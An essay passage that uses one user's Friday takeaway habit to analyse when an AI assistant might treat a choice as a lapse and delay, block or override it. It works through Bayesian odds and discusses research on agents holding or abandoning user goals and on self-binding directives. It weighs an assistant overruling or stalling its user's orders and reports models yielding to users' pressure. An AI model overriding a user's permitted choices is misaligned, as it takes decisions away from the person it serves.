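Suppose the assistant starts at even odds (1 to 1) that ordering is a lapse. Dana has resolved to cook, says she regrets ordering, and has promised a friend £20 if she orders again. The assistant estimates that the resolution and the regret each double the odds, and that the promise triples them.

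| What the assistant assumes | Odds of a lapse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each signal counts in full | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 to 1 | 0.92 |
| The regret only repeats the resolution | 2 × 3 = 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| The regret only repeats the resolution, and the commitment is worth just 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 to 1 | 0.75 |

The first row is right only if each signal adds new evidence. Dana may regret the curry on Saturday only because she remembers telling the assistant that she would cook. In that case, anyone who had made the resolution would also report regret, so hers shouldn't change the odds again. The last row also allows for people accepting commitments by mistake, as many gym members seem to have done.

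The starting odds matter as much as any of the signals. If the assistant starts at 1 to 4, all three signals at full strength raise the odds only to 3 to 1. A developer who sets the starting odds for millions of users is therefore deciding how readily the assistant will treat their choices as lapses.

### Weighing the two mistakes

The assistant can err by repeating a lapse or by overriding an order that Dana endorses. Suppose the second mistake is four times as bad, because it takes a decision away from her and leaves her without the dinner she wanted, whereas repeating a lapse only adds one more curry to many. If *p* is the probability of a lapse, ordering has an expected harm of *p* and overriding has an expected harm of 4(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so the assistant should override only if *p* is higher.

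The first two rows of the table pass this test and the third fails, so the decision depends on how far the signals overlap. Facts about a particular Friday can also change the decision. If Dana has worked until eight, and late nights are three times as common among the orders she endorses as among her lapses, the 12 to 1 odds of a lapse fall to 4 to 1, a probability of exactly 0.8.

The threshold is lower for milder actions, so an assistant that is far from sure enough to withhold a curry can still be sure enough to buy ingredients. Suppose that having ingredients in the fridge would prevent half of Dana's lapses, and that buying them needlessly is a quarter as bad as a lapse. Buying them is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above one third.

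Asking Dana is often better than either ordering or overriding. Imagine 100 Fridays on which the probability of a lapse is 0.75. If the assistant always orders, it repeats 75 lapses, at a cost of 75. Now suppose it asks beforehand, at a calm time, and her answer is right 80% of the time:

- She says she would rather not order on 60 of the 75 lapses and on five of the 25 endorsed evenings. The assistant overrides all 65, and its five mistakes cost 20.
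- On the other 35 evenings she says she wants the takeaway. The assistant orders, repeats 15 lapses, and incurs a cost of 15.

The total is 35 instead of 75, so asking is worth up to 0.4 of a lapse each time. At a probability of 0.92, the same question lowers the total for 100 Fridays only from about 31 to 25, and may not be worth the bother to her. Asking at seven on Friday evening doesn't help if she would say yes either way.

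### Five things the assistant could do

| Action | What it means for Dana | The mistake it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the habit | The curry arrives at half past seven | Repeating a lapse, and adding an order to the record that she didn't choose |
| Follow the plan | Ingredients arrive and no takeaway does | Holding her to a plan she has dropped or never meant |
| Ask at a calm time | A question on Sunday or Thursday | Relying on an answer that underrates how tired she will be, or pestering her |
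| Add a delay | Her order goes through after 20 minutes | Making her wait when she has a good reason to order |
| Enforce a rule she set, with an exit | Takeaway stays blocked on Fridays unless she lifts the block | Enforcing an outdated rule, or letting the exit become a reflex |

*SwitchTube* (2026), which describes an experimental video app, reports that digital self-control tools generally cut screen time more when they enforce a goal more severely or add more friction. But less screen time is a good result only if the user still has the goal, and strictness makes a tool just as effective at enforcing a mistaken rule.

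An order that the assistant places unprompted is different from one that Dana asks for. At a probability of 0.75, the assistant could reasonably buy the ingredients, ask her on Sunday, and not order a curry unprompted. If she then asks for one at 7:04 and has set no rule against it, the assistant should order it. Stalling would use a power she never gave it, and she could open the delivery app herself in ten seconds anyway. Delays and blocks are easier to justify when she has asked for them, knows how to lift them, and has agreed to when they expire.

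### When Dana disowns the plan

Suppose the assistant reminds Dana on Friday that she wanted to cook, and she replies that she isn't that sort of person. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. Lang imagines an AI adviser that models its user both as they are now and as they aspire to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat a generous host has cooked. When the adviser mentions the aspiration, the user disowns it.

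When a user disowns an aspiration, the adviser's model of the user may have been wrong, the user's values may have changed, or the user may be making excuses for a lapse. "I never cared about that" suggests the first and "I no longer care about that" suggests the second, but someone making excuses could sincerely say either. An adviser will indulge excuses if it always accepts the user's latest statement, and will block real change if it always defends the original aspiration.

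Lang uses Agnes Callard's work on aspiration to narrow this down. Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In an extrinsic conflict, a person has two compatible values but can't act on both, as when a visitor with one day in town has to choose between a hike and a concert. In an intrinsic conflict, the values oppose each other, and the person can't see the situation from both points of view at once. When the vegetarian thinks as a vegetarian, the taste of meat doesn't matter to her, but it still does from her older point of view. On Callard's account, an akratic person acts on the point of view that she doesn't endorse after deliberation.

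Lang concludes from this that the adviser should support the endorsed point of view by default but let the user challenge it, because the other point of view may be a new aspiration that she can't yet put into words. Lang suggests that Huckleberry Finn may have been in this position when he helped Jim.

The distinction fits the vegetarian better than it fits Dana. She values both a restful evening and saving money, and on most Fridays she can't have both, so her conflict looks extrinsic. Lang infers that an adviser can rule out akrasia in such cases. But Dana could judge that the savings matter more tonight and order anyway, which would meet all of Davidson's conditions for akrasia. She could also break a resolution. An assistant that followed Lang's test would probably miss many ordinary lapses.

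Lang's main proposal is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user each give reasons and can question the other's. The adviser contributes patterns from the record, and the user contributes what she knows about her own mind and life. If a change is sudden, large and poorly explained, the adviser asks for more justification before it updates its model. The user has to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. Feeling that she has betrayed herself counts as evidence of akrasia, and feeling distant from the old aspiration counts as evidence of real change, though neither is conclusive. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser leaves its model unchanged and waits.

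Dana's assistant can do what she asks without updating its model of her goals. If she is tired at 7:04 on Friday, says she has gone off cooking and asks for a curry, the assistant can order it but leave cooking in the plan until it has asked her on Sunday.

The burden of proof is more doubtful, because it favours people who are good at giving reasons. Emily left her doctorate on impulse and couldn't have explained why, but Arpaly thinks she was right to leave. Someone who rationalises every takeaway will have an explanation ready. How long a new view lasts seems a better test than how well the user defends it. If Dana still says on Wednesday morning that she has gone off cooking, the assistant should believe her, even if her only reason is that she is bored of it.

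### How current assistants handle such conflicts

Tests published in 2026 show AI models making both of the errors that Lang describes. *Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on service tasks that ran over several sessions while users' goals changed. The agents failed mainly because they relied on earlier sessions to judge the user's present situation, without checking whether that information still held. If Dana had given up cooking in March, such an agent would keep buying her leeks.

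Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found the opposite error. They wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as avoiding injury and wanting extreme workouts. One copy of the Qwen3 model defended the goal for ten rounds while another copy played the user and argued against it. The defender increasingly sided with the immediate preference. Giving it a description of the user made no significant difference, but it gave way significantly more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience. An assistant may therefore yield more readily to "You know what sort of week I've had" than to a general argument about rest.

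Both sides of these conversations were AI models, and a third model judged who had won, so real users might have affected the assistant differently. The scenarios are also written so that the long-term goal is the genuine one, and they test whether an assistant holds firm once it knows this. Dana's assistant has the harder task of finding out which goal is genuine. An assistant that doesn't yet know might sometimes be right to give way after ten good arguments.

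Knowing the user can also make a model less compliant. In another of Kelley and Riedl's tests, which used personal questions from Reddit, eight of nine models were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem when given a description of the user. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models resist more as advisers than as peers. That is plausible, but the two roles came with different tasks, so something else about the tasks could explain why the models resisted more.

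Other benchmarks measure skills that an assistant would need. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether an agent asks about preferences that will matter only in a later session, which is what Dana's assistant does when it asks on Sunday about Friday. *π-Bench* (2026) scores personal assistants on how well they work out unstated intentions and whether they complete the task. An assistant that ordered a curry unprompted could score well on both measures, and Dana might still wish it hadn't. To test for lapses, researchers would need real users who state a plan, make a choice, and judge that choice weeks later without knowing what the assistant had concluded.

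### Commitments that produce their own evidence

An assistant could also collect such data as it works. Schrage's 2026 working paper, *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, starts from Thomas Schelling's idea that the dieter who buys ice cream and the one who eats it at midnight are rival players in a game. An AI agent acting for someone sides with one of these players, usually the one who typed the last instruction. Older commitment devices, such as hiding the cigarettes, left almost no record of how well they worked, so Schrage wants devices that measure their own effects.

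The assistant would store what it proposed, what the user committed to, and what the user finally did. The gap between the commitment and the final action is "commitment drift". Comparing only the proposal with the final action can miss a change of plan. Suppose the assistant proposes curry, Dana replaces it with lentils on Sunday, and she orders curry on Friday. Her order matches the proposal, even though she planned to eat lentils and abandoned that plan.

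For important decisions, Schrage proposes a "Reflective Escrow", in which the agent finishes a piece of work but holds it until the user revises the instruction. The user has to change an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off, not just the wording. Schrage's sample charter for a finance chief's agent applies the same idea to overrides: the agent asks what has changed, rather than asking for confirmation, and if nothing has, it makes that visible. For Dana, "My sister is here" would count as a changed constraint, but "I just want it" would not.

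A log like this could replace some of the assumed numbers in the Bayesian example. Suppose Dana lifts her Friday block 20 times, gives a reason each time, and says three weeks later whether she approves. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Reason she gave | Later approved | Later disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Work ran late | 7 | 1 |
| Tired | 3 | 9 |

Tiredness was Dana's reason on nine of the ten evenings she disapproved of and three of the ten she approved of, so it triples the odds that she will disapprove. Late work divides those odds by seven. The assistant could then lift the block without comment when her calendar shows a late meeting. Twenty evenings give only rough estimates, and later disapproval may reflect a change of mind instead of a lapse, but these multipliers would at least come from Dana's own judgments.

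Schrage's paper proposes a design and makes some predictions but tests neither. The design also has gaps. In one example, a finance chief has told an agent to flag any contract renewal that raises the price by more than 5%, then orders it at 11 p.m. to push one through. The agent logs the conflict without complying or refusing. But if the contract expires at midnight, holding the renewal amounts to refusing it. A block that works also produces no evidence about the orders it prevents, because Dana cooks and never finds out whether she would have been glad of the curry.

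The log would also be sensitive, since a delivery company would pay to know on which evenings Dana gives in. Schrage says such systems need rules on consent and data ownership. Schrage also accepts that people may not want this much measurement and that most decisions don't need it. It probably isn't needed for Dana's dinner, though it might be for her savings.

### Instructions to ignore later instructions

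Suppose Dana goes further and tells the assistant on Sunday, "Don't let me order on Friday, whatever I say." At 7:04 on Friday she cancels the instruction. Psychiatrists have faced a more serious version of this problem since the 1970s. In a self-binding directive, a person with an episodic illness such as bipolar disorder asks clinicians to treat her during a future crisis even if she refuses at the time.

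Many people who might use these directives like the idea. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report a British survey in which 77% of 932 people with the diagnosis thought a self-binding statement was a good idea and 10% did not. Support was higher, at 82%, among the 565 who gave usable reasons, partly because undecided people were less likely to explain their answer. The question began "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. The response rate was 5.6%, so people with strong views may be over-represented.

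The respondents' reasons matter more for an assistant than the percentages. Among supporters who explained their answer, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. They mostly described a clear shift into a state in which they can't make sound decisions. Among those who rejected directives, 40% said their thinking when unwell is still valid, and one described mania as happy and productive. Others worried they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document.

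*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026) follows a woman it calls Jessica through a crisis. When she was well, she wrote that clinicians should follow her plan even if she later objected. When she became manic, she disowned the plan, saying she had written it while depressed. This was plausible, because the team had paused the drafting during a period of low mood. Almost a year after her detention in hospital, she endorsed the original plan again and kept the self-binding part.

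The clinicians could deal with her objection because Jessica had recorded in the document that her depression had lifted and had described how she behaves when she can no longer decide for herself. A psychiatrist had also assessed her ability to decide at the time. But only two of the 13 or more professionals she met during the crisis used the document. This is a single case, and the researchers chose it partly because she was keen to share her story.

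Deciding when a directive applies is difficult even when it has legal force. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed 21 people in the Netherlands, where the law has provided for directives since 2008. One user's directive allowed "a bit of excitement", which she admitted was hard to tell from the start of an episode. Another said that her sister had noticed a relapse weeks before the professionals did. Some interviewees worried about outdated directives, and about court procedures that take longer than a crisis takes to develop. The interviewees were broadly in favour of directives, but nearly all had either written one or worked with people who had.

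Dana's assistant can borrow some of this practice. When she sets a rule, the assistant can record why she wants it, what state she is in, which evenings are exempt, and when the rule expires. After each Friday when the rule mattered, it can ask whether she wants to change the rule.

The justification for letting clinicians overrule a patient doesn't extend to an assistant overruling Dana. Most supporters of directives would accept being overruled by clinicians because they expect to lose the ability to decide, and being tired on a sofa doesn't take that ability away. Clinicians also examine the patient in person and are legally accountable, whereas an assistant may have only a text message to go on. Dana's cancellation should therefore take effect, after any short delay she agreed to. The assistant can treat it as covering only this Friday and ask her on Sunday whether the rule still stands.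 A rule she can lift may still help, since a Dutch policy expert told van Melle and colleagues that for some people simply having a directive was enough to keep them in treatment voluntarily.

### Evidence that the assistant creates

All of these methods rely on what Dana tells the assistant, and the assistant influences what she says. Kanwal and Tran point out that a system that shapes preferences also helps generate the signals it is supposed to satisfy.

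An assistant can easily elicit reports of regret by asking leading questions. Suppose that when the assistant asks a neutral question on Saturday, Dana reports regret after 60% of lapses and 30% of endorsed orders, so a report of regret doubles the odds of a lapse. If the assistant instead writes, "You planned to cook but spent £18 on a curry. Do you regret it?", she might say yes after 90% of lapses and 75% of endorsed orders. She reports regret more often, but each report now multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the assistant kept doubling the odds, five reports of regret would multiply them by 32, when the correct factor is at most about 2.5.

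An assistant can also weaken a resolution while helping to form it. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports lower commitment and less intention to act among people who used more elaborate chatbots to set their goals. If Dana's assistant turns "I'll cook on Friday" into a twelve-step plan and she loses interest, it shouldn't conclude that she never meant to cook.

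A user may come to endorse whatever the assistant does. After three months of delivered ingredients, Dana may cook faster and say she is glad of the change. If the assistant had instead ordered curry automatically for those three months, she might say that Friday curry is the best part of her week. If she would approve of either policy afterwards, her approval can't show which one the assistant should have chosen.

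This is a problem for one of Kanwal and Tran's proposed tests, which judges an assistant's influence by whether the person endorses the result at the end. An assistant could pass by changing the person, so Kanwal and Tran also want limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. They describe a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, under which a system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. Doing nothing always satisfies that rule, so the assistant would often do nothing.

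Lang calls the general danger the Interference Problem. People tend to trust machines too much, so a user may accept a false description of herself and start to act accordingly. The risk is greatest for people who consult the assistant constantly and have few others to talk to. Lang recommends a cautious default of plain text and factual statements, which the user can change. Lang also argues that influence a person has agreed to and can oversee is better than the advertising she already faces. That seems fair, though Lang concedes that when a user agrees to a personalised assistant, she can hardly foresee how it will affect her.

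The assistant can measure some of its own influence. It should separate what Dana said before it began intervening from what she said afterwards, and give the earlier answers more weight when judging whether she wanted the intervention in the first place. With her permission, it could also leave the reminder of her plan out of its question on randomly chosen Saturdays. If she regrets half of her curries when the message mentions the plan and a quarter when it doesn't, the reminder accounts for about half of the regret in the first group.
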